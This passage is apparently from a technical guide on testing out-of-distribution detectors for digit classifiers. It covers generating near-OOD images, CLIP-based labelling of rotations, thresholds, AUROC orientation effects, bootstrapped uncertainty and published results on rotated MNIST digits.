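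The researchers also found that detectors ranked in broadly the same order on generated and standard OOD sets, and suggest that testers might not need an outside dataset. But the order sometimes differs. With the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10, for example, a Wide-ResNet scored higher than an Inception network on house numbers (0.99 against 0.93) but lower on near-OOD images (0.82 against 0.84). A similar ranking also doesn't show what the detectors respond to, since a better network may improve every score.

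### Editing images with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, give the tester more control over what stays the same. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adds less than the full amount of noise to a real training image, then has the model remove it while following a new label. To decide where to make changes, the method compares the noise the model predicts with a label to the noise it predicts without one. The predictions should differ most where the object is and least in the background. The method then replaces the object and preserves the background, for instance when it turns a barn into an airliner.

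This produces a matched pair of images, which a GAN that starts from random numbers doesn't. With digits, the tester could replace a 4 with a K while keeping the pen width and position. The amount of noise is hard to choose, because too little leaves the original object almost intact and too much changes the background as well.

Yoon and colleagues made these images to train detectors, and three more recent methods also generate images for training. *GOOD* (2025) uses a classifier to steer a diffusion model towards unlikely images. *BOOD* (2025) creates OOD features and turns them into images. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) edits real images with the help of a language model, and uses the energy score to keep the results near the boundary between ID and OOD. A tester could use any of these methods, but the last one's images are unsuitable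 for evaluating the energy score because it was used to make them.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on images from a diffusion model. When the change in meaning was small, most detectors did better on these images than on real photographs. The researchers suspect that the detectors picked up patterns peculiar to generated images. A tester who generates new characters should therefore use the same model to generate ordinary digits as a control, and compare the detector's scores on the two sets.

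Generating digits may not require a diffusion model. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, found that variational autoencoders were good enough for making MNIST test images, while diffusion models did better on ImageNet. Near-OOD detection remains difficult. In *DUO* (2026), the paper's own method separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.876, but most of the other diffusion-based detectors performed close to chance.

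### One rotation, different effects

The two-by-two design assumes that the tester knows whether a transformation changes meaning. For some transformations, this depends on the class. For example, a half turn changes a 6 into a 9 but leaves an 8 as an 8. Similarly, a photograph of a car on its side suggests an accident, while an apple on its side is ordinary.

Akhavan Anvari, Kashefi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Anomaly Detection Generalization through Knowledge Exposure*, try to sort transformations automatically for each class using CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. They reason that CLIP's training images show apples at many angles but few cars on their sides, so its features should change more when a car is rotated than when an apple is.

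The method applies each transformation to all the images in a class and computes CLIP's features for the original and transformed sets. It then calculates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features, the least total movement needed to turn one into the other. It treats the two transformations with the smallest distances as preserving meaning and the two with the largest as changing it. A small network learns to place images close to their meaning-preserving versions and far from the others, and a separate program then uses the network's features to detect anomalies.

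Some results match common sense. For buses and trains, flipping was harmless and a quarter turn changed the meaning, according to CLIP's distances. For fruit, a quarter turn was harmless and altered colours were not. But turning a bus on its side makes the scene abnormal without changing the object, so the rotated bus would remain in the top row of the two-by-two table for a program that only names objects.

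### Whether CLIP can stand in for people

An appendix by Akhavan Anvari and colleagues shows a problem with relying on CLIP. For cars, the largest distances came from random noise and a glass-like blur, neither of which turns a car into anything else. The researchers used human judgment to relabel rotated cars because these are the more obvious anomaly in the real world. CLIP's distance apparently measures damage to the image as well as changes in meaning. The method also ranks transformations against one another, so it always marks two as changing meaning, even if none of them do.

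The detector trained this way did poorly at telling the two kinds of transformation apart. When every transformation of the normal class counted as harmless, its average AUROC was 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 on photographs of house-number digits. When some transformations counted as anomalies, the averages fell to 0.55 and 0.51. It still beat the competing methods on this harder test, but the researchers had used CLIP's distances, with human corrections, both to label the test and to train their detector, which may have given it an advantage.

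CLIP could also miss the same changes as the detector. If neither is sensitive to the direction of a stroke, both will classify an upside-down 4 as ordinary, and the tester will count the detector as correct even though people see something strange. The risk is greatest for detectors that use CLIP's own features. *OODBench* (2026) sorts images with more than one vision-language model to reduce the effect of any single model's mistakes, but models trained on similar pictures may make similar mistakes.

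A tester can check CLIP against the human ratings of rotated digits. For each digit and angle, the distance between the original and rotated sets should rise and fall with the average oddness rating. It should be small for an upside-down 8 and large for an upside-down 4. Rotating a digit by 20 degrees and back controls for blur. Upside-down 6s may be far from upright 6s in CLIP's features but close to 9s, so the tester should measure the distance to all ten classes.

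### Checks before an image enters the test

People should label every generated image, or a random sample if there are too many. The eleven-button task used for rotated digits works here too. The tester might accept a near-OOD image if at least 16 of 20 people press "not a digit", and a shifted image if at least 16 choose the original digit. Images that fail can go into a separate set of ambiguous cases.

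Riccio and Tonella's study shows why these labels matter. They asked 220 people to classify images from five test generators, with "not a handwritten digit" as an option. Two of the generators used a generative model to alter 5s. People recognised at least 99% of the results as digits, but only 54% to 58% of those were still 5s. The rest would be mislabelled in a test of shifted 5s, and they would be useless as new characters because most had become other known digits.

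Riccio and Tonella also tried two automated validators, which were themselves OOD detectors based on how well an autoencoder could reconstruct an image. These validators rejected some images that people accepted and accepted some that people rejected. They accepted 35% of the images from a tool that covers parts of a digit or changes its brightness, while people accepted 81%. They accepted all of another tool's ImageNet pictures, while people accepted 60%. The human figures exclude images on which the two raters disagreed, which made up half of the images for the ImageNet tool.

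The next check compares each new image $x$ with every training image $x_i$ and finds the closest:

$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert_2$$

If a generator has copied a training digit with only slight changes, $d(x)$ will be unusually small. The tester can judge what counts as small by computing the same distance for ordinary test digits. Moving a digit by one pixel can greatly increase the distance, so the tester should also compute it for small shifts of $x$. Looking at the closest pairs side by side will reveal any "new" character that is really a badly drawn 4.

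Finally, the tester trains a simple classifier to separate the new characters from ordinary digits using only pixel statistics, such as the total ink, the number of pixels at each brightness and the sharpness of the edges. The classifier should fail, because if it succeeds, a detector could also succeed without responding to the characters' shapes. It is given no information about where the pixels are, because even a simple classifier can recognise digits from pixel positions and could legitimately use them to separate an A from a 4.

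With 200 unseen images from each set, guessing scores 50%, give or take about 5 percentage points. If the classifier scores 70%, the tester can look for the statistic responsible and match the sets on it, for example by pairing each letter with a digit that has the same amount of ink. Held-out 1s will often fail this check because they are thin and have little ink. The tester can then use only the thicker 1s or report that digit separately.

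## Scoring the test and ruling out false explanations

The tester can now run the detector on the office's test set. A rotated 4 may get a high score because of its orientation, but blur, a badly chosen threshold or chance could produce the same result.

### One threshold for every image

The tester sets the threshold at the score that 5% of the 2,000 upright digits reserved for this purpose exceed. The same threshold applies to every angle and control, and to all ten digits, because the detector doesn't receive the digit's label. If the detector flags 9% of upright 8s and 1% of upright 1s, the tester should compare the rate for rotated 8s with the 9%.

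Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that researchers running benchmarks often set a new threshold for each OOD dataset, which nobody can do for a detector in use. They tested ODIN, a detector based on softmax probabilities, on a CIFAR-10 network. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, it missed 4% of the pictures in one OOD set and 51% of house numbers. A stricter threshold, chosen using CIFAR-100, reduced the missed house numbers to 17% but raised false alarms from 5% to 20%.

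Papers define FPR95 differently. Some set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents, instead sets it to catch at least 95% of the anomalies and reports the share of clean inputs flagged. On rotated digits, the benchmark's method would give every angle its own threshold, so the flagging rates at different angles would not be comparable.

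### Response curves

For each digit, the tester plots the median score and the flagging rate against the rotation angle. The two plots can differ because scores may rise through 40 degrees of rotation before any cross the threshold, and may keep rising after the detector flags every image.

A good curve doesn't have to rise steadily to 180 degrees. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) plots the uncertainty of several models for the digit 6 alone. Uncertainty rises between about 40 and 160 degrees and again between 240 and 320, but not around 180, where the 6 looks like a 9.

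Curves for all ten digits together are harder to interpret. In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) used the predictions that Ovadia and colleagues had collected on rotated digits. For each image, they listed the most probable digits until the probabilities added up to 95%. Beyond about 120 degrees of rotation, these lists became shorter and contained the correct digit more often. Kompa and colleagues attribute this to symmetric digits such as 0 and 8.

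*Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) also found that accuracy rose near 180 degrees of rotation. However, a measure that penalises confident mistakes hardly improved there for some of the models, possibly because those models confidently classified 6s as 9s and 9s as 6s.

### Four measures

The first measure is the AUROC at each angle. For digit $d$ and angle $\theta$, it is

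$$A_d(\theta) = \Pr\big(s(x_\theta) > s(x')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(s(x_\theta) = s(x')\big)$$

where $x_\theta$ is a random example of the digit after rotation and $x'$ is a random clean, upright example of the same digit. A value below 0.5 means that rotated digits tend to get lower scores than upright ones. This measure shows whether the scores separate the two groups, but it doesn't show what causes the separation or how many images the detector flags at the office's threshold.

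The orientation effect removes the part of the AUROC that processing artefacts can explain:

$$O_d(\theta) = A_d(\theta) - A_d^{\text{control}}(\theta)$$

The control AUROC compares matched controls with the same clean digits. For a 4 that reaches 60 degrees in two turns, the control is the same 4 turned once and then back. The test set has such pairs only up to 90 degrees, but exact quarter turns can rotate the double-turned digits further, to 100, 120, 150 and 180 degrees, without adding blur.

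AUROC can't exceed 1, so a detector that reacts strongly to the control can show only a small orientation effect. If the control's AUROC is 0.98, the effect can be at most 0.02, even if the detector also responds strongly to orientation. The tester should therefore report both AUROCs as well as the difference.

A control removes only the artefacts the tester has thought of. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate how far photographs had been rotated. One network's average error rose from 2.8 to 24.5 degrees when he re-saved the rotated test photographs as JPEG files. JPEG compression leaves a faint grid of 8-by-8-pixel blocks that rotates with the photograph, and the network had learned to estimate the angle from this grid.

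Woehrer confirmed this with noise textures, which have no orientation of their own. A grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so he counted an estimate as correct if it was within 5 degrees of the true angle, ignoring quarter turns. Random guessing would score 11%. The network scored 13% on textures without a grid and 96% on textures with a strong one. He also stamped grids onto photographs at 20 degrees to the picture's own orientation, and two models' estimates matched the grid's angle rather than the picture's in 97% of cases.

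MNIST images have no JPEG grid, but a similar probe works for them. The tester draws a disc, which looks the same at any angle, and applies exactly the same processing to it as to the digits. If the detector's score for the disc changes with the angle, the detector is responding to the processing.

The remaining two measures are rank correlations over individual images:

$$\rho_H = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}\,s(x_i),\ \mathrm{rank}\,h(x_i)\big)$$

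$$\rho_E = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}\,s(x_i),\ \mathrm{rank}\,e(x_i)\big)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is either the share of people who misread image $i$ or its mean oddness rating, and $e(x_i)$ is 1 if the classifier misreads the image and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The human measure $\rho_H$ shows whether the detector gives its highest scores to the images that people find hardest or strangest. It can't show whether the detector and the people are responding to the same feature. Oddness is usually a better choice for $h$ than human error, because people name most rotated digits correctly, so their error rates would barely vary. Error rates would also count it as a mistake when people read an upside-down 6 as a 9.

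Error consistency, which Ollikka and colleagues used to measure agreement between people and networks, has a similar problem. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that it can't be high when one side makes many more errors than the other. It is also noisy, and in their simulations the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images.

The error measure $\rho_E$ shows whether flags would catch the classifier's mistakes. Its maximum depends on how many mistakes there are. For a large test with a share $p$ of images misread,

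$$\rho_E \approx \sqrt{3p(1-p)}\,(2A_E - 1)$$

where $A_E$ is the AUROC for separating misread images from correctly read ones. A detector that separates them perfectly gets 0.87 if the classifier misreads half the images but only 0.52 if it misreads a tenth. The tester can compare $\rho_E$ between detectors attached to the same classifier, but for different classifiers $A_E$ is safer.

Both correlations can be high just because the quantities being compared all change with the angle. In *Defensive Perception* (2023), a network trained on upright digits was tested on digits rotated in 5-degree steps up to 90 degrees. Its performance fell by more than 90%, while its confidence fell by only 14%. Uncertainty from dropout followed the error much more closely. But a measure of the angle alone would also rise with the error. To find out whether a detector can pick out the misread digits, the tester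 should calculate the correlations separately at each angle and then average them, which would give the angle measure a score of about zero.

The two correlations can disagree because the classifier may correctly read an image that people find strange, or misread one that they find normal. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a more general reason to expect mismatches. Some detectors measure the classifier's uncertainty and others measure distance in its feature space, and neither is the same as being out-of-distribution. A high $\rho_E$ with a low $\rho_H$ suggests that the detector is useful for catching the classifier's errors but doesn't track what people find strange. The reverse suggests that it tracks what people find strange but would miss many of the classifier's errors.

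### A constructed example with two detectors

This example uses two hypothetical detectors and invented numbers. The blur detector reacts to softened strokes at every angle. The orientation detector reacts to the direction of the strokes and does not react to round 0s. The tester rotates each digit twice to reach its final angle. On the matched controls, the blur detector has an AUROC of 0.70 and the orientation detector has an AUROC of 0.50.

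| Image | Blur detector, AUROC | Blur detector, orientation effect | Orientation detector, AUROC | Orientation detector, orientation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at 30° | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 at 60° | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 at 90° | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 at 30° | 0.70 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 3 at 60° | 0.70 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 3 at 90° | 0.70 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 4 at 30° | 0.70 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
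| 4 at 60° | 0.70 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 4 at 90° | 0.70 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The detectors look equal on average AUROC alone, but their orientation effects differ. The rows for 0 show that the orientation detector isn't reacting to just any rotated image. The tester can confirm the diagnosis with exact quarter turns, which don't blur the digits. For a 4 at 90 degrees, the blur detector's AUROC would fall to about 0.50, while the orientation detector's would stay at about 0.95.

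The flagging rates differ too. If each detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold accepts 95% of clean digits, the blur detector flags about 18% of the images in every row. The orientation detector flags 5% of the 0s and about 75% of the 4s at 90 degrees, which the office's specification requires it to flag.

For the correlations, take six digits, all turned by 90 degrees so that the angle can't explain the result.

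| Image at 90° | Blur detector's score | Orientation detector's score | Mean oddness (1–7) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | Correct |
| Narrow 0 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 | Correct |
| 8 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | Wrong |
| 7 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 | Wrong |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.3 | Wrong |
| 3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 5.6 | Correct |

The orientation detector ranks the images almost as people do, swapping only the 3 and the 4, so its $\rho_H$ is 0.94. The blur detector's is 0.03. The correlation with the classifier's errors is 0.49 for the orientation detector and 0.10 for the blur detector, where the highest possible value with three errors in six images is 0.88. The orientation detector falls short of that maximum mainly because of the 3, which people find strangest but the classifier happens to classify correctly. Six images are far too few to support a conclusion, but the rated subset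 has 200 at each of its five angles.

### How certain the numbers are

For a flagging rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

MNIST's test set has about 1,000 images of each digit. At that sample size, a 5% flagging rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a difference between 4% and 6% at neighbouring angles may be due to chance.

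The formula fails when the tester combines angles, because rotated copies of one digit aren't independent. An untidy 4 may get high scores at every angle. The office's 8,000 rotated images of each digit come from only 200 source images. If those 8,000 were independent, a 5% rate would have a standard error of 0.24 percentage points. If all 40 copies of a source image always got the same response, the standard error would be 1.5 points, the same as for 200 images. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in tests that ask language models several questions about one passage. In one case, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

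The tester calculates a confidence interval for each measure by bootstrapping over source digits. Each repetition draws 200 source digits per class at random, with replacement, and includes all the rotated copies and controls of each digit drawn. The tester also redraws the clean digits, uses them to set a new threshold, and recalculates every measure. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each measure give its interval. Redrawing the clean digits matters because an error in the threshold moves every flagging rate in the same direction.

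Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, tested this approach on simulated data modelled on a blood test for pigs, with six samples per animal. When samples from the same pig were clearly correlated, an ordinary bootstrap that drew samples one by one produced 95% intervals that contained the true AUROC only 55% to 82% of the time. Drawing all of a pig's samples together raised this to about 94%.

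Keeping the copies together also makes the estimate of the orientation effect more precise. A digit that scores high after rotation often scores high as a control too, so subtracting the two scores cancels part of the variation between digits. Miller recommends paired comparisons between models for the same reason. If two rates each have a standard error of 1 point and a correlation of 0.5, their difference has a standard error of 1 point, instead of 1.4 if they were uncorrelated.

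The choice of participants adds uncertainty to $\rho_H$. *Physion* (2021), which compares how well people and models predict physical events, resamples participants to compute intervals for such correlations. The tester should resample both participants and source digits.

None of this accounts for the randomness of training. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design from different random starting points. The networks were about equally accurate on ordinary images, but the FPR95 of one detector, RankFeat, ranged from 47% to 85% across five of them. The energy score did better than RankFeat on some networks and worse on others.

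Random variation also affects results on digits. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split MNIST's digits into known and unknown classes in five ways and ran each split with 100 random seeds. The softmax score's AUROC varied considerably even within one split. They then ran five detectors 1,000 times each on colour images and repeatedly sampled five runs per detector, the number many papers use. Chance largely determined which of three detectors scored best in these samples.

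The number of networks the tester needs depends on the claim. The office has one classifier, and testing it is enough to decide whether to install its detector. A general claim that the energy score responds to orientation covers every network that the same training could have produced, so the tester should train at least five, show each one's curve, and avoid ranking detectors whose results overlap.

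### How the test goes wrong

Six mistakes are common enough to check for, and each leaves a sign in the results.

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Testing one angle or a narrow band | The conclusion changes when the tester adds 90° or 180°. |
| Pooling the digits | The overall curve falls near 180° while the curves for 3, 4 and 7 stay high. |
| Tuning the detector on rotated images | The AUROC is high for rotation but drops for a change that the tuning didn't include. |
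| Testing a detector whose training included rotations | The curve stays flat across the trained angles, or the detector reacts to rotation and little else. |
| Comparing batch scores with single-image scores | The AUROC rises with the size of the batch. |
| Expecting a steady rise to 180° | The tester records misses on upside-down 0s and 8s, which people find ordinary. |

Some published tests rotate digits through only a narrow range of angles. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) uses 10,000 MNIST digits rotated by 30 to 45 degrees. This range is reasonable for testing whether uncertainty predicts errors on moderately tilted digits, but it can't show what happens when a 4 is turned on its side.

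Tuning a detector on part of the test dataset can inflate results even if the tester scores it only on held-out images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a simple linear detector to half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the AUROC was 0.945. It fell to 0.747 when they fitted the detector only to other OOD datasets, because the first detector had partly learned to recognise the particular dataset it was fitted to.

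Similarly, a detector tuned on some 4s at 45 degrees may do well on other 4s at 45 degrees without responding to unfamiliar orientations in general. Tuning without any rotated digits is safest. Lee and Kang found no inflation when they tuned only one constant on a separate validation dataset.

Rotations in the training data can make a good detector look bad. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a test labelled one class as OOD although the model had trained on it. The detector correctly treated the class as familiar, and its AUROC was 0.326. When the researchers left the class out of training, the AUROC was 0.911. Kirchheim and colleagues, for example, trained with random rotations, so a detector built on one of their networks might rightly accept a tilted digit.

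*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018) trains a network to predict whether a picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A detector that uses this prediction should react to a sideways 4, because its network was trained to predict the angle. That reaction gives little reason to expect the detector to react to a letter A.

Averaging scores over a batch makes a weak signal look strong. Suppose a tilt raises the average score by a fifth of the standard deviation of individual scores. For single images, the AUROC is about 0.56, barely better than guessing. If the detector averages scores over batches of 100 independent digits, each batch all tilted or all upright, the AUROC is about 0.92. The batch AUROC does not measure how well the detector flags individual digits.

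### What a validity claim requires

A tester can claim that a detector responds to orientation only if the interval for the orientation effect lies above zero for the digits and angles that the detector is required to flag. The detector must also flag those images often enough for the office's purpose. With thousands of images, an effect of 0.02 can be statistically clear even if the detector misses most sideways 4s.

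The detector must also not respond to changes that don't matter. It should flag blurred upright digits, digits moved by one pixel and upside-down 8s about as often as clean digits. Passing this test counts only if the same detector responds to other changes, because a broken detector that never responds would pass too. Kvinge and colleagues found that the softmax outputs of untrained networks changed less under rotation than those of networks designed to handle rotation, probably because untrained networks hardly respond to any input.

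Finally, the result should hold when the tester makes the images differently. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) reports that a network's accuracy at its worst angle could differ by more than 20% depending on the interpolation method. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which distorts images smoothly, found that the interpolation method mattered only for very small distortions. The tester can find out whether it matters for a particular detector by repeating part of the test with another interpolation method, and with digits that were rotated as full-size scans and then shrunk.

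Agreement between these versions supports a claim about rotation, but a claim about meaningful changes in general also needs tests on held-out digits, handwritten letters and invented characters. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) found that the ranking of detectors changes from one dataset to another, so success with rotation is weak evidence of success with letters.

A user can't tell from the scores which change has occurred. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared CIFAR-10 detectors on several kinds of OOD image and found that the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily, although most were clearly higher than those for ordinary images. A tester whose results meet all these conditions for rotation could therefore report that orientation causes the office's detector to flag most 3s, 4s and 7s turned by 60 to 120 degrees, but not that a flagged digit must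 have been rotated.

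## Results for detectors built on a classifier

Since 2015, researchers have rotated MNIST digits to test whether a classifier becomes less confident as its inputs move away from the training data. Most reported confidence and error rates, not the share of digits a detector would flag at a fixed threshold. Their experiments are still relevant because detectors based on softmax scores, dropout, ensembles or feature distances all depend on what a classifier has learned.

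### A single digit at many angles

Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, with dropout before its last layer. They rotated one handwritten 1 to make twelve images and passed each image through the network 100 times, with dropout switching off different units each time. For the three highest-scoring digits, they plotted the logits and softmax probabilities from all 100 passes. The network classified the first five images as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the last five as a 7.

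At the start of the series, the logits for 1 were far above the others. In the middle, the ranges for different digits overlapped, and the probability of a 5 could be almost anything from 0 to 1, depending on which units were off. Gal and Ghahramani thought that a system should send images like these to a person to label. A detector that used only one softmax output would have missed the problem whenever that output gave a high probability to 5.

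The plot shows that dropout can reveal uncertainty about a rotated digit, but not how often it does. If it worked for only one in five images of a 1, a researcher who tried ten images would still have an 89% chance of finding at least one good example. The digit 1 is also an unusual choice, because it is little more than a dash on its side and looks like a 1 again upside down.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, rotated a 1 to demonstrate a different kind of network. Its last layer gives each digit $k$ an amount of evidence $e_k$, which can't be negative, instead of a probability. With $K$ classes, the uncertainty is

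$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)}$$

With ten digit classes, an image that produces no evidence has an uncertainty $u$ of 1, and an image that produces 40 units of evidence for one digit and none for the others has a $u$ of 10/50, or 0.2. Training penalises evidence for wrong digits, so an image that the network can't classify should produce little evidence for any digit. Like the energy score, $u$ depends on the overall level of the outputs as well as the differences between them.

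An ordinary LeNet with softmax classified the rotated 1 as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, assigning high probability to both wrong answers. The evidential network's uncertainty rose after about 50 degrees, and its class probabilities fell sharply. This would suit the office, which wants its detector to flag 1s rotated by 60 degrees or more, but the result again covers only one digit.

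Soni, Shah and Moore (2020), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks*, recorded activations from across the network, summarised each class by the mean and variance of every activation, and measured an image's Mahalanobis distance to the two most likely classes. They labelled an image uncertain if the two distances were nearly equal, and an outlier if it lay outside both classes taken together.

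Rotating a 1 slightly reduced a LeNet's softmax confidence from 99% to 74%. At a larger rotation, given in the paper as "90%" (presumably 90 degrees), the network classified the digit as a 7 with 99% confidence. A detector that flagged anything below 90% confidence would have flagged the slightly tilted 1 but accepted the sideways one. The distance method assigned the sideways 1 high uncertainty and placed it between a 7 and a 4.

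That verdict would be enough to send the digit to a clerk. But the method classified the sideways 1 as an ambiguous image from within the training distribution, not as an outlier. The outlier check is also questionable, because it measures the distance to the sum of the two class averages, which need not be near either class.

### Results for the whole test set

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues moved from single images to the full MNIST test set. They compared seven methods on LeNet, with ten training runs each, at rotations of up to 180 degrees and under cyclic shifts. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for all the methods, but the quality of their probabilities differed. One measure of this quality is the Brier score, which can be written as

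$$B(x) = \sum_k \big(p_k(x) - y_k\big)^2$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. Complete confidence in the correct digit scores 0, complete confidence in a wrong one scores 2, and equal probabilities for all ten digits score 0.9. (Ovadia and colleagues divide the sum by the number of classes, which doesn't affect comparisons.)

One of the seven methods was temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence. It divides every logit by the same number $T$ before applying softmax:

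$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

Developers choose the temperature $T$ so that confidence matches accuracy on a validation set of ordinary images. In a classifier with two classes, a gap of 5 between the logits gives a top probability of 0.993, and setting $T = 1.5$ lowers it to 0.966. A sideways digit with the same gap also gets 0.966, even if the classifier is nearly always wrong about sideways digits. On the shifted digits, nearly every method other than plain softmax had a better Brier score than temperature scaling.

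Temperature scaling helps a detector even less. With two classes, it doesn't change the order of the confidences, so the AUROC of the softmax score stays the same. It can change the order with ten classes, but the temperature is a single constant fitted to upright digits, so it contains no information about rotation.

Stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over many samples of the weights, did best on MNIST. It was the least accurate method on upright digits but had by far the best Brier scores under large shifts. Ensembles did best on photographs but not on digits. Most methods also made confident predictions on notMNIST letters, so good probabilities on ordinary digits did not guarantee low confidence on new characters.

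Kompa and colleagues used the same predictions to make their lists of probable digits, so their study reanalyzes this experiment rather than independently replicating it. The lists should contain the correct digit about 95% of the time. For upright digits, every method's lists contained it more than 99% of the time. The table shows the averages across the rotations.

| Method | Digits per list, upright | Digits per list, rotated | Lists with the correct digit, rotated |
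|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 1.03 | 1.75 | 47% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.06 | 2.27 | 52% |
| Ensemble of ten | 1.04 | 2.09 | 52% |
| Dropout | 1.06 | 2.33 | 55% |
| Variational inference | 1.55 | 4.85 | 71% |

Variational inference included the correct digit most often, partly because its lists were long. A random list of that length would contain the correct digit about 49% of the time. Kompa and colleagues suggest using list length itself as a rough signal of shift. Under cyclic shifts, list length had a correlation of 0.9 with the size of the shift, although those shifts also split many of the digits in two.

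### Confidence at each angle

Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2021) give results for every 15 degrees of rotation in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*. They used ResNet-18, which has about 11.2 million weights and is much larger than LeNet. Their method starts from an ordinary trained network and estimates how much its weights could vary while the network still fits the training data. Storing how all the weights vary together would take about 500 terabytes, so the method does this only for the 42,438 weights with the largest estimated variances and treats the rest as fixed.

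The method then turns the uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about each logit, and shrinks the logits accordingly:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{z_k(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}v_k(x)}}\right)$$

where $v_k(x)$ is the variance of the logit for digit $k$. This resembles temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image. If the variance is 0, the logits stay as they are, and if it is 8 for every digit, they shrink by about half. A sideways 4 can therefore lose confidence while an upright one keeps it, which a single temperature can't achieve.

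The next table shows the plain network's error rate and the calibration error of four methods. The results for VOGN, another form of variational inference, come from one training run, while the other results are averages of three runs.

| Angle | Error rate, plain network | Calibration error: plain | Ensemble of five | Subnetwork method | VOGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
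| 30° | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 45° | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 60° | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 90° | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 120° | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 150° | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 180° | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

At 60 degrees of rotation, the subnetwork method roughly halves the plain network's calibration error, from 0.48 to 0.25, but doesn't classify any more digits correctly. It is also underconfident on upright digits. VOGN shows the same pattern more strongly. Some of the two methods' advantage at large angles may therefore come from being less confident about everything, which would improve calibration there without helping a detector separate rotated digits from upright ones.

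Daxberger and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 55 networks, but adding networks helped little, and the gains levelled off at around 15. Yet ensembles did much better than the plain network at separating MNIST from Fashion-MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.90 (give or take 0.09 between runs) against 0.72. From that result alone, a tester might expect ensembles to respond strongly to rotation as well.

Between 60 and 135 degrees, the calibration errors changed mainly because accuracy did, so a falling calibration error doesn't mean that a network has detected the rotation. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this estimate, the plain network's average confidence stayed between 0.82 and 0.85 over this range, while its error rate varied between 63% and 84%. The subnetwork method's average confidence stayed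 between 0.59 and 0.62.

The probabilities were also poor in absolute terms. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct digit, averaged over the test set. Giving every digit a probability of 10% would score −2.30. At a rotation of 60 degrees, the plain network scored −4.29, the ensemble −3.60 and the subnetwork method −2.10. From 75 degrees onwards, every method in the comparison scored below −2.30.

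### The recovery towards 180 degrees

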